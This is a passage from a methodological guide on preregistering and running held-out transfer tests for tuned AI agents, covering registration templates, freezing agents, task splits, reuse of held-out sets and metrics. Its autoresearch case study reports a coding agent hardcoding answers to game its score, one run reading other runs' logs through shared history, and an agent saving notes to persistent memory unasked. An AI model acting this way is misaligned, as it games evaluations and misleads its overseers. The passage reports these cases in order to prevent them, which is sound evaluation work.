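Each specification produced an anchoring index. Zero means the anchor had no effect, and a positive value means estimates moved towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Someone could pick three models from different families and present their consistent human-like anchoring as a robustness check. A different selection would support the opposite conclusion. A transfer claim has the same weakness if a team runs its harness on six new models and reports only the three that improved.

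Vaccaro presents the simulation only as an illustration, and it doesn't estimate a false-positive rate. Of the six factors, only the outlier rule changes how data already collected are analyzed. The other five change the experiment, so some of the spread must come from real differences between models and questions. For those five, a claim should be no broader than the range of conditions tested.

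#### The template

Vaccaro's template adds fields for agent research to an ordinary preregistration. Researchers enter the exact model version, sampling parameters, token limits, timeouts, retry limits and the full text of their prompts. If they use a provider's interface, they also enter the interface version and the date of access, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. If a language model will score the answers, they register its version and prompt, and how they will handle refusals and disagreements between two judges.

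Researchers preregister the primary outcome, statistical test, decision rule and treatment of malformed or refused responses for the main analysis. If they plan to test several models or prompt variants, they list them all beforehand and report them all afterwards. A plan can have stages, provided it states the rule for moving between them. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it is above 90%.

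In two fields, researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried before registration and whether early results shaped the hypothesis, and they attest that data collection hasn't begun. They also say where they will share raw outputs and code.

#### Vaccaro's replies to critics

Horton and colleagues, who study language models as simulated economic agents, see little benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because expense used to discourage people from searching for a good result. Analyses of published studies are also nearly free to repeat, yet researchers who conduct them widely endorse registration.

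Vaccaro argues that open code is not enough, even though anyone can rerun a cheap experiment, because the code reproduces only the path that the researchers published and busy reviewers rarely try the others. For a tuned agent, rerunning the code on the same held-out tasks also repeats any peculiarity of those tasks, and new tasks are seldom cheap.

Someone could also search widely and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's answer is the field for pilot history, though it relies on honesty. Lying in that field is riskier than leaving something out, because a false entry is a definite lie on a dated record.

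Other critics say that preregistration ties research to significance tests, or that any one registered specification is arbitrary. Vaccaro points out that researchers can register an estimate with an interval, or a prediction target, just as easily as a p-value. They can also register a set of models and prompts with a rule for combining the results, though this answers the second objection only for the models and prompts in the set.

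### What a registered line can close

The table applies this to the eight choices, using an imaginary test with 120 held-out tasks.

| Choice | Registered line that closes it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The verdict depends only on the paired difference in pass@1, scored by the archived checking script. | Whether pass@1 matches what users care about |
| Exclusions | Timeouts and refusals count as failures. A trial is invalid only if the log shows that the task server was down. | Judgement calls about unclear logs |
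| Retries | Each invalid trial gets one rerun. The rule is the same for both agents. | Kinds of failure that nobody foresaw |
| Model version | Both agents use the same dated model version, in alternating runs within one week. | Unannounced changes by the provider |
| Subset of tasks | All 120 tasks count. Results by task type are exploratory. | Whether the 120 tasks represent the kind of work in the claim |
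| Number of trials | Each agent attempts each task three times, and nobody adds trials later. | Whether three attempts at 120 tasks are enough |
| Comparison | The baseline is the agent before tuning, with the same token and time limits. | Whether a simple untuned alternative would do as well |
| Wording | A positive verdict reads: "The gain transfers to new tasks from these four sources, with this model." | How other people repeat the claim |

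Some of the problems in the right-hand column are gaps in the rules, such as how to judge an unclear log. A team can narrow these gaps by having someone who doesn't know which agent produced the log make the decision. The others, such as unrepresentative tasks, are design problems that a more precise plan won't fix.

### Whether preregistration changes results

If researchers follow a fixed plan, the inflation from these choices disappears. Registration may not have this effect in practice, because people may write vague plans or ignore them. Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but the record is more mixed than that.

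#### Large heart trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

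Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations. Placebo comparisons were about equally common in both periods, and industry involvement was widespread after 2000, which should have favoured positive results. They acknowledge that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help, and that the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Reporting standards also tightened in the same years.

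The outcomes also changed, but this doesn't seem to explain the drop in the success rate. Before 2000, about half the trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. But among trials whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

A bigger difficulty is that, although the later trials were registered before publication, many can't have been registered before they began. The public registry opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. The comparison is therefore better evidence about declaring outcomes before publication than about registering a plan before any data exist.

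#### Psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. *Positive result rates in psychology*, a conference version of the same project, describes how they searched for papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis" or a variant of it, and counted partial support as support.

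A gap of 52 points is hard to dismiss, but it combines several effects. Registered reports limit analytic freedom and guarantee that negative results are published. Researchers also decide when to use the format, and may choose it for ideas they doubt, such as an earlier finding they suspect won't replicate. The comparison can't show how much of the gap would remain if a team only posted its plan on a registry and submitted the paper in the usual way.

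A later comparison isolates that case better. It matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, none of them registered reports, with 193 unregistered studies on related topics from the same years. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Average effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (correlations of 0.29 against 0.36), but the difference wasn't significant. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116, and 55% of them justified the sample size with a power calculation, compared with 23% of the others.

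This result has weaknesses. In preregistered studies, the researchers counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis, but in the others they counted nearly every result, including minor ones the original researchers may not have cared about. Studies with larger samples also detect more true effects, which could hide a drop in false positives, although adjusting for sample size made no difference. All the studies were published, so journals' preference for positive results could have affected both groups.

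None of these comparisons assigned studies to registration at random, and none involved AI agents. Together they suggest that registration helps most when the plan names one primary outcome and the result will be published whatever it is. There is only weak evidence that posting a plan reduces false positives on its own. For a transfer test, these findings favour a short plan with a single metric and a commitment to publish.

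### Objections

#### It suits exploratory engineering badly

People who build agents get ideas by looking at failures and changing things, so they can't register all of those ideas in advance. Gelman and Loken similarly say that the most important hypotheses in their own applied research came from studying the data. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, surveyed 519 researchers and found that the need to explore data and the time required were among the main reasons for not registering. Many also expected preregistration to reduce creativity, although two-thirds viewed it favourably.

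Registration covers only the final test. A team can tune however it likes beforehand and explore the held-out results freely afterwards, as long as it labels those findings exploratory. Vaccaro adds that a surprising finding becomes more credible if a registered follow-up confirms it.

In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) use an example to show why relabelling matters. Ann and Bob both expect one training technique to beat its rivals, but both find that a different one wins on three datasets. Ann reports the technique that won, while Bob keeps looking for datasets until he finds three on which his favourite wins. Ann's result is useful if she presents it as exploratory, but a rule that held her to her original hypothesis could push her to do what Bob did.

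*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 comparable standard papers. They rated the registered reports higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity. These were published papers, so the ratings can't show which projects people abandoned or never started.

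Part of the objection still holds. Søgaard and colleagues point out that if researchers must register before the data exist, each dataset supports only one registered study. A team that has seen its held-out results faces a similar limit and needs new tasks to test the next version. Registering every version would be impractical for a team that changes its agent every week, so it makes more sense to save the registered test for versions the team intends to make a public claim about.

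#### A team can register a bad test

A plan can be precise, public and faithfully followed, and still test the wrong thing. If Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi had registered their Terminal-Bench comparison exactly as they ran it, 12 of the 22 test tasks would still have been used for tuning. A registered test on ten new tasks would be too small to detect a modest gain. Readers may also treat the word "preregistered" as a mark of quality and skip the details.

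Registration makes a bad design easier to spot while it is still easy to change, because someone has to write down the task list and sample size before the run. It isn't meant to certify the design. For an important claim, the team can ask outsiders to review the plan first, as in a registered report. Søgaard and colleagues list this early criticism as a benefit of registration, but note that it takes reviewers' time.

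#### Failed registrations can go unreported

Suppose a company registers separate tests of ten tuned agents, none of which is really better than its baseline. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. The company can publish only that one without departing from its plan. Medicine has had this problem on a large scale. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, but only 48% of negative ones. Simmons and colleagues concede that their disclosure rules can't reveal experiments that nobody writes up.

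A public registry shows that the other nine tests existed, so readers can ask what happened to them and discount the one success if nobody answers. But this works only if people look at the records, and some registries are harder to search than others. In the survey by Imai and colleagues, 70% of researchers said they check registration documents at least some of the time when they review a paper.

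Registered reports offer a stronger remedy, because publication doesn't depend on the result. More than 300 journals had adopted the format by 2025, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. A company testing its own agent is unlikely to wait for a journal, but it can still register all ten tests in one public document that sets a deadline for posting every result.

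## Freezing the agent and setting aside the held-out tasks

A transfer test compares one tuned agent with one baseline agent on one set of tasks. If the team can change any of these after registering the plan, the plan doesn't constrain the test much. The first step is therefore to fix both agents and the tasks, and to record them so that a later change would be detectable.

### What to freeze

The usual way to record a file is to register its hash, a short string that an algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from the file's contents. Changing even one character in the file changes the hash. A team can therefore keep its prompts private until the test is over, then publish them so that anyone can check them against the registered hash.

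| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact dated version, or a hash of the weights if they are public |
| Prompts and notes | A hash of every file whose text reaches the model, including worked examples |
| Tools and control code | The code revision and the version of every library |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, output length, reasoning effort and anything else that affects how the model generates text |
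| Budgets | Limits on requests, tokens, steps and time in each trial |
| Memory | A hash of what the agent remembers at the start, and whether it may add to it |
| Scorer | A hash of the checking scripts, plus the version and prompt of any model that acts as a judge |
| Tasks | A hash of the task files and of the list saying which tasks are held out |
| Random seeds | Every seed, including those that the operating environment sets |
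| Baseline agent | All of the above |

The baseline is easy to neglect. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which describes a search for better harnesses, uses each benchmark's own reference agent as the baseline, taken from a fixed revision of its public code. It replaces only the part that calls the model, so the original harness and every competing one use the same model.

Memory needs an explicit rule because some agents learn as they work. If the agent keeps its notes between tasks, by the 80th held-out task it has learned from the previous 79, and the result depends on the order of the tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) loads one saved version of the agent's memory, skills or harness, keeps it fixed for all held-out tasks, and switches off reflection and updates.

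A frozen agent can still treat each task differently. In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes a new harness for each test task after looking up similar cases in a bank of past runs. They froze the bank and gave the system no scores or labels during the test, so they tested a fixed procedure for writing harnesses.

The *HarnessMinusMinus* team froze its models, prompts and scorers, but for 17 launches of one benchmark it hadn't recorded a seed that Python sets at startup. The benchmark's simulator used that seed to order some messages, so fixing the model's own seed didn't guarantee identical runs.

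It also helps if the test program enforces the freeze. In *EMMA* (2026), the code that loads the tasks checks their fingerprint and does not run if the fingerprint doesn't match.

### Naming the distance

A claim of transfer can cover a short distance or a long one.

| What is new | Example | What a gain would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | The same tasks, run again | The development gain wasn't one lucky run |
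| Tasks from a known family | New bugs in the same code repositories | The tuned agent didn't just learn particular answers |
| Task families | Bugs in other repositories or languages | The gain doesn't depend on one kind of task |
| Benchmark | Tasks from another source, with another format and scorer | The gain survives a change of format |
| Underlying model | The same harness around another model | The harness doesn't just fix one model's habits |

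(New seeds on old tasks test whether a result repeats, so a gain there shouldn't be called transfer at all.)

The registered claim has to specify one of these distances, because results at different distances can differ. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tuned harnesses on software problems from public Python repositories. They tested them on 108 newer Python problems and on 107 still newer problems in five programming languages, with only 20 of the problems in Python. Their best harness beat the strongest competing method by 3.1 percentage points on the first set (42.3% solved against 39.2%) and by 8.4 points on the second (37.7% against 29.3%). The lead was larger on the less familiar problems, where we might have expected it to be smaller, so neither result could have substituted for the other.

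A team that measures transfer at several distances can choose afterwards which results to report. Huang and colleagues tuned harnesses on three benchmarks and ran each on six others, which gave 18 comparisons with the untuned harness. The score rose in eight, fell in one and stayed the same in nine. They fairly call this selective transfer, but a less careful team could report only the rises. If the plan had named SWE-Bench Pro as the only target, each harness would have had one clear result. The harness tuned on command-line tasks gained 5.9 points there, and the other two scored the same as the untuned harness.

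A transfer test on a new model should still use held-out tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tuned a harness with GPT-5.4 and moved it unchanged to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate rose by 8.0 points on the tuning tasks but by only 3.4 on the held-out tasks. Huang and colleagues moved their command-line harness to six other models and saw gains of 4 to 23 points. However, the tasks came from the benchmark they had tuned on, its held-out split had only 18 tasks, and they gave no confidence intervals.

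Changing several things at once makes a failure hard to explain. *Bad Genius* took a harness tuned on one document benchmark with GPT-5.6 Sol and ran it on 150 questions from another with GPT-5.4. The average gain was zero, with an interval from −3.3 to +3.1 points. The new benchmark, the new model or both could have been responsible. In one test, the HarnessMinusMinus team changed the benchmark but kept the model. It moved a frozen harness from small web-page tasks to long forms, adapting only the entry point and screen size.

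The wording of the claim should match what the team held out. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) reviews 17 agent benchmarks and finds that, of the eight meant to cover any task in a domain, only one held out suitable tasks. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) suggests placing each claim in a hierarchy, such as household tasks, then object manipulation, then indoors. If the team holds out several task families, the plan should also specify which ones count as new, because the results could influence that choice if it were made later.

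### Splitting the tasks

The simplest mistake is to split the data by run instead of by task. *GRADE* (2026) describes models that learn from the structure of agent runs. One of its datasets has 600 runs of only 35 tasks, so a random split puts runs of the same task in both the training and test sets, and a model can do well by recognising the task. With that split, adding information about run structure seemed to improve the score by 0.085. When all runs of a task were kept in the same set, adding it lowered the score by 0.011.

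Different tasks can also be near-copies of each other. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, has several variants of each trick question and keeps all variants of a question on the same side of the split. HarnessMinusMinus leaves numbered and pop-up variants of its web tasks out of the benchmark altogether.

If nobody has labelled the families, the team can build them from similarity scores. The method in *Gym-Anything* (2026), a collection of more than 12,000 computer-use tasks, works like this:

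1. Score the similarity of pairs of tasks.
2. Link every pair that scores above a threshold.
3. Treat all tasks connected by links, directly or through other tasks, as one group.
4. Starting with the largest group, assign each whole group to the training or test side, whichever is further below its target share.

This flagged 197 pairs of tasks as exact duplicates, 517 as rephrasings and 1,354 as very similar, along with several hundred in which one task contained the other. About 94% of the groups had only one task, so the rule barely constrained the split.

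The threshold determines what a gain on the test side would mean. About 98% of the pairs shared some steps, usually because both tasks used the same program and its menus, and the researchers allowed those pairs to be split between the two sides. This is reasonable for a claim about new tasks in familiar software, but a claim about new software would require holding out entire programs.

A team should also not be able to keep redrawing the split until it gets a convenient one. Registering the random seed helps if the team does so before seeing the split. For one benchmark, EMMA avoids using a seed by sorting the tasks within each subject and difficulty level and putting every fifth task in the training set.

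### Choosing tasks that could go either way

A task that both agents always solve, or always fail, has a paired difference of zero. One of Huang and colleagues' six target benchmarks had a baseline score of 100%, so no harness could have improved it. If 60 of 100 held-out tasks are like this and tuning adds 10 points on the other 40, the overall gain will be 4 points. Dropping the 60 tasks wouldn't make the result more significant, because the standard error would grow in the same proportion as the gain. But the team could use the 60% of trials it saved to test more tasks of medium difficulty.

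*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping tasks with a pass rate of 30% to 70% among earlier agents, a range it calls a practical heuristic. The method needs results from at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and it fails when few tasks are in that range, as on the SciCode benchmark, which had about four such tasks. It also goes out of date, especially after agents improve sharply.

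The trials used to choose the tasks must be separate from the trials in the test. Suppose the baseline solves every task half the time, and the team keeps only the tasks it failed on its first attempt. If those attempts also count in the comparison, the baseline scores 0%, while an equally capable tuned agent scores about 50%. The team can remove this bias by running fresh baseline trials for the comparison or by choosing tasks based on other agents' results. It can also choose tasks using a difficulty estimate that involves no agent. For one group of tasks, *SkillGLoW* (2026) uses the benchmark's own difficulty label and keeps problems rated at 15 minutes to an hour.

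Tasks that every agent fails need checking before anyone treats them as hard. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 command-line tasks that no agent had honestly passed. Of these, 78 remained candidates for solvable but unsolved tasks. Another 14 had faulty reference solutions or checks, 8 ran into infrastructure limits, and 4 could be passed only by exploiting a flaw. For the last 21, nobody had shown that a solution existed.

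Filtering tasks by difficulty narrows the claim, since a gain on tasks of medium difficulty may not extend to much harder ones. The plan should therefore state the difficulty range along with the tasks selected.

### The autoresearch study

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran the same tuning problem with and without many of these precautions. Two coding agents, Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5), wrote part of an app that checks whether people have memorised passages of the Quran. That part takes a noisy speech-recognition transcript, identifies the recited verses, and divides the transcript among them. It should abstain if the recording isn't a recitation.

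The coding agents tuned a program rather than an agent, but they used the usual tuning loop. Each coding agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. The score is the sum of the error rates for detecting verses, splitting the transcript and abstaining, so zero is perfect. The starting program, which always abstained, scored 2.

#### Study 1

In the first study, the coding agents could tune on all 258 recordings, and their final scores came from the same recordings. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078, an apparent tenfold lead for Codex. But Codex was only modestly ahead when Claude Code stopped, after about 13 experiments, and gained most of its lead afterwards, largely by memorising answers.

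Every verse has a six-digit identifier, so the researchers could count how many each final program contained. Codex's three programs had 39, 19 and 41 hardcoded identifiers, and Claude Code's had none. One Codex program matched a single garbled transcript directly to its answer. The scoring report made hardcoding easy by printing the correct verses after every miss, and the instructions didn't forbid it.

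#### Study 2

For the second study, the researchers split the recordings into 151 for tuning and 107 for the held-out test. They removed the correct answers from the scoring report, told both coding agents that a held-out set existed, and isolated each run from the others. They themselves scored the final programs on the held-out recordings. They fixed three hypotheses before the runs.

| Hypothesis | Result |
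|---|---|
| H1. The gap between tuning and held-out scores will be much larger for Codex | Confirmed: 0.231 for Codex, 0.052 for Claude Code |
| H2. Codex's lead will narrow or reverse on held-out recordings | Half confirmed: the average reversed (0.251 against 0.121), but not for the expected reason |
| H3. Both will still be far better than the starting program | Confirmed: every run was at least 3.4 times better |

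One recording caused the reversal. Codex's held-out scores were 0.087, 0.588 and 0.079. In the second run, its program mistook a recording that wasn't a recitation for one. The held-out set had only two such recordings, so this mistake added 0.5 to the score. Without the abstention part of the score, Codex averaged 0.085 and Claude Code 0.121 (lower is better), so Codex's programs were better at the main job. The researchers had expected the opposite after Study 1, and they credit the written hypotheses with making the surprise believable.

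H1 depends on the same recording, although the researchers don't say so. Without abstention, the average gap is 0.065 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code, which few people would call "much larger". The researchers had divided the four non-recitation recordings evenly between the two sets. That was the best split available, but two recordings are too few to measure how often a program abstains correctly.

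None of the programs in Study 2 contained hardcoded verse identifiers. The researchers had made four changes at once: they added the held-out set, withheld the answers, told the coding agents about the split, and isolated the runs. The study therefore shows that the combination worked, but not how much each change contributed. Askarbekuly and colleagues suspect that telling the coding agents about the split mattered less than making memorised answers useless. To test this, they would have to vary only whether the agents are told.

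#### Leaks between runs

Keeping the runs separate was harder than expected. One Codex run in Study 2 started in a folder that shared its version history with other runs, and it used that history to read the Study 1 logs and a Claude Code run's unfinished solution. Twice, Claude Code saved notes for "future runs" in its persistent memory without being asked. No later run read them, but only because the researchers never reused a folder. The researchers also started one run in a folder where the held-out file was visible.

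The researchers discarded the affected Study 2 runs, published their logs and started again. Each new run got a fresh copy of the project without the earlier history, logs or held-out file. Removing access is safer than telling an agent not to look, since none of these agents had broken an explicit rule. For a tuned agent, researchers should also check account-level memory and global settings, which can carry information from development into the test.

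Hashing the data also helped when both coding agents independently flagged the same tuning recording as mislabelled. The researchers corrected the label after both studies, released the corrected data as a new version, and kept the original version as the reference for the reported results.

They then chose the program with the best held-out score, 0.079, for the real app. They acknowledge that this choice used the held-out results, so its score is no longer an independent estimate.

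### How often a held-out set can be used

For a single registered verdict, the safest rule is to run the held-out set once, after every other choice is final. A team that keeps improving its agent will want to reuse the tasks, because new ones are expensive.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, explain why reusing held-out tasks is risky. Repeated testing and selection on noise would cause false gains even with fresh tasks each time, but standard corrections deal with both. Reuse adds another problem. The team designs later versions in response to earlier results on the same tasks, so those versions are no longer independent of the tasks used to judge them.

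#### The REUSE method

Their method, REUSE, makes a limited form of reuse safe under two assumptions:

- The evaluation tasks are a random sample from the kind of work in the claim, drawn independently of the starting agent, the development data and everything else that shapes the search.
- The people or programs making new versions learn only which version, if any, the test accepted. They see no scores, transcripts or results for individual tasks.

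If both hold, then with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted version is better on the whole population of tasks than the one it replaced. With α = 0.05, the chance of any false acceptance during the search is at most 5%.

The argument works by counting. If the only feedback is a list of accept and reject decisions, the next version can depend on the evaluation tasks only through that list. Suppose each round tests K candidates and p of the previous t − 1 rounds ended in an acceptance. There are C(t−1, p) · K^p possible lists, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds from t − 1. REUSE divides the allowed error among all of them, so each comparison gets

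δ = α / [ t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) ]

For tasks scored pass or fail, the test uses only those where the new and old versions had different outcomes. If the new version is no better, it should win each of these at most half the time, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least as many heads as the new version has wins, with one fair coin flip per task. REUSE uses part of δ for this test and the rest for a lower bound on the size of the gain.

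The cost is that each use needs stronger evidence. If d is the share of tasks on which the two versions have different outcomes and n is the number of tasks, the gain at which acceptance switches from unlikely to likely is roughly

√( 2d · ln(2/δ) / n )

The table applies this with α = 0.05, one candidate per round and different outcomes on 30% of tasks.

| Use of the set | Versions accepted so far | Gain needed with 120 tasks | Gain needed with 2,000 tasks |
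|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 16 points | 3.9 points |
| Fifth | 0 | 20 points | 4.8 points |
| Fifth | 2 | 24 points | 5.8 points |

With 120 tasks, even the first use requires a gain that few tuned agents will show on new tasks, so REUSE is practical mainly for teams with thousands of tasks that cost little to run.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE by having a small language model propose changes to a program that classifies records in a public dataset, with up to eight candidates in each of 200 rounds. They repeated the search 30 times with 2,000 evaluation examples and checked every accepted change on 50,000 separate ones. A simple rule of accepting the best-scoring candidate led to about 390 acceptances, of which 75 were false. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, none of them false. The final improvement was nearly the same, at 7.04 points for the simple rule and 7.02 for REUSE. The false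 acceptances therefore did no lasting harm here, but a team that used the simple rule and claimed every accepted change helped would have been wrong about one in five of them. Nobody has yet shown that REUSE works as well for long agent tasks.

#### When a fresh set is needed

The restriction on feedback is stricter than most teams' practice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving system that hides the held-out cases from its tuning agents but extracts the overall held-out pass rate after every iteration. If that rate influences what anyone tries next, the set has become a validation set. The paper supports one generalisation claim with a rise of 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, close to the 11.1-point rise on the training cases. The held-out rise is a net gain of two cases, which is weak evidence even if the held-out results never influenced tuning.

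A team should replace its held-out set if any of these apply:

- Someone tuning the next version, or the tuning program itself, has seen the held-out tasks, transcripts or scores.
- The agent could write to its memory during the last test, and the next version inherits that memory.
- The next version uses a newer model that may have been trained on the published tasks.
- The new claim covers a different distance, such as new families instead of new tasks.
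- Under REUSE, the gain needed for acceptance has become larger than the tuning could plausibly produce.

A held-out set is easiest to replace when the benchmark keeps releasing new tasks, as the monthly source used by Wang, Ge and colleagues does. Otherwise, the team can draw several held-out sets from the same source at the start, register a hash of each, and open only one per claim.

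## Choosing the metric and the comparison

With the agents and tasks frozen, the team decides which number the verdict will depend on and what the tuned agent has to beat. If the primary metric is well defined, two people working from the same logs will compute the same number. For most transfer tests it is a weighted average of paired differences:

D = Σ wᵢ · (Tᵢ − Bᵢ)

Tᵢ is the share of the tuned agent's trials on task i that succeed, Bᵢ is the same share for the baseline agent, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

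### Defining the primary metric

The plan must first define success. If the scorer gives partial credit, the team can average the credit or set a pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranks models by the share of tasks they pass on every attempt, with a pass mark of 0.75. Moving the mark to 0.70 or 0.80 changed the ranking only slightly, but at 0.90 the correlation with the original ranking was 0.74 (1 would mean an identical order).

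Each trial is one unit, no matter how much the agent does in it. A harness in *MESH-Harness* (2026) may draft and repair several programs, but only the final program counts.

When the held-out tasks come from several families, the measured gain depends on how they are weighted. Suppose tuning raises the score by 10 points on 80 coding tasks and lowers it by 10 points on 20 web tasks. The overall gain is 6 points if every task counts equally and zero if every family counts equally. The right choice depends on whether the claim is about a typical task or a typical family. *MESH-Harness* uses both methods, giving three text datasets equal weight but pooling its mathematics problems.

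Xu and Chen (2026) show in *What Does a Harness Repair?* how much the token limit can matter. When Qwen3-14B had 512 tokens for its reasoning and answer together, it almost never reached an answer to their questions about ageing and survival. Switching the reasoning off and allowing 1,500 tokens raised its accuracy from about zero to 20.3%.

Xu and Chen count unreadable output as wrong, which is sensible because users can't use it either. They then split the gain between questions with readable answers under only the new setting, under both settings, and under only the old one. In 7 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain came mainly from answers becoming readable. That is a real gain, but it doesn't show better reasoning, and a higher token limit might achieve the same thing.

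Studies differ on whether to count a crashed trial as a failure. In their study of harness evolution, Wang, Zhu and colleagues count sandbox crashes and timeouts from the model provider as failures. *TransHarness* (2026) reruns trials interrupted only by an infrastructure fault, but counts agent errors, exhausted budgets and incomplete test reports as failures. Counting every crash as a failure is simpler, but it penalises agents that make more calls. If one call in a thousand fails, an agent that makes 100 calls per trial loses about 10% of its trials, while one that makes 40 loses about 4%. Rerunning avoids this penalty but requires a clear definition of an infrastructure fault.

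The plan also has to list any requests the agent should refuse, so that a refusal counts as correct on those requests and as a failure on every other task.

### Average success, any success and every success

If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then

pass@1 = p

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, rather than in at least one. A benchmark score averages this chance over tasks, so which of two agents ranks higher can depend on k. Suppose agent A succeeds half the time on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 45% of the tasks and never on the rest. If attempts are independent, A scores higher at k = 1 (50% to 45%), but B scores higher at k = 2 (45% to 25%).

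| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| B | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The ranking of real models also depends on the metric. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%.

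*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen tuned agents with their starting versions over eight runs of each task. In four cases, tuning moved the average success rate and pass@8 in opposite directions, as it had in Kim and colleagues' study. One agent's average on a set of command-line tasks rose by 2.7 points while its pass@8 fell by 3.4.

With n trials on a task and c successes, the usual estimates are

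pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Both need at least k trials per task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 trials, for which the pass^8 estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%. It interprets this as a 2.2% chance of satisfying eight users in a row, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would manage that 17% of the time. The estimate is right on average, but with 10 trials on one task it can only be 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. It becomes useful when averaged over many tasks.

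The k attempts must also be separate trials. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes code that treats the unit tests in one submission as separate attempts. By that method, an agent that passes 4 of 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6% and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although both passed 40% of their tests.

Pass@1 suits most transfer claims. Pass^k is better for an agent that will change customer records unsupervised, and pass@k makes sense only if something, such as a test suite, can pick out the successful attempt.

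### Composite scores

A composite score combines several measures into one number, and a component with few cases can dominate it. If the score adds up error rates, one mistake in a component with n cases moves it by 1/n. A single recording reversed the ranking in the Quran app study this way. Small components are also noisier. With error rates around 50%, a component with 100 cases has a standard error of 5 points and one with 4 cases has a standard error of 25, so the smaller component accounts for 96% of the variance of their sum.

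Conversely, a shared component that tuning never changed can hide the effect on the rest. *MetaAct* (2026) tests learned rules that block an agent's bad actions. In one calculation, 85 of the 98 correct blocks came from a rule about pointless repetition that was active in both versions. On the combined score, the rules seemed worse when the system that wrote them had more evidence. When the researchers scored only the rules under study, precision was higher with more evidence (0.778 against 0.625).

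It is usually safer to define success as meeting every requirement. Li and colleagues count a trial as a success only if the agent makes the right changes to the database and no unwanted ones. Each trial then counts the same, and the team can report results on each requirement as secondary measures.

### Cost, safety and lost abilities

Secondary measures need to be defined as exactly as the primary one, even though the verdict doesn't depend on them. For example, the plan can define cost as the average price per trial, including failed trials, with tuning cost reported separately. In *Beneath the Surface*, eleven of the sixteen tuned agents had a higher average success rate than before tuning, and eight of those eleven cost more per trial.

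A safety measure should count harmful actions directly, because an agent can fail a task without doing damage or do damage while completing it. For a customer-service agent, the preregistered plan could count every change to an order that differs in any way from the correct one.

To detect lost abilities, the team can pair trials by task and trial number, then count the pairs that went from failure to success and those that went from success to failure. The difference between these counts, as a share of all pairs, is the net gain. Each of the sixteen agents in *Beneath the Surface* solved some tasks that its starting version never had, and failed every time on others that its starting version had solved. One gained 13 tasks and lost 10. Some of this turnover must be chance. An unchanged agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight runs, so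 two sets of runs will often differ in which tasks were solved. Running the baseline twice would show how much turnover to expect without tuning.

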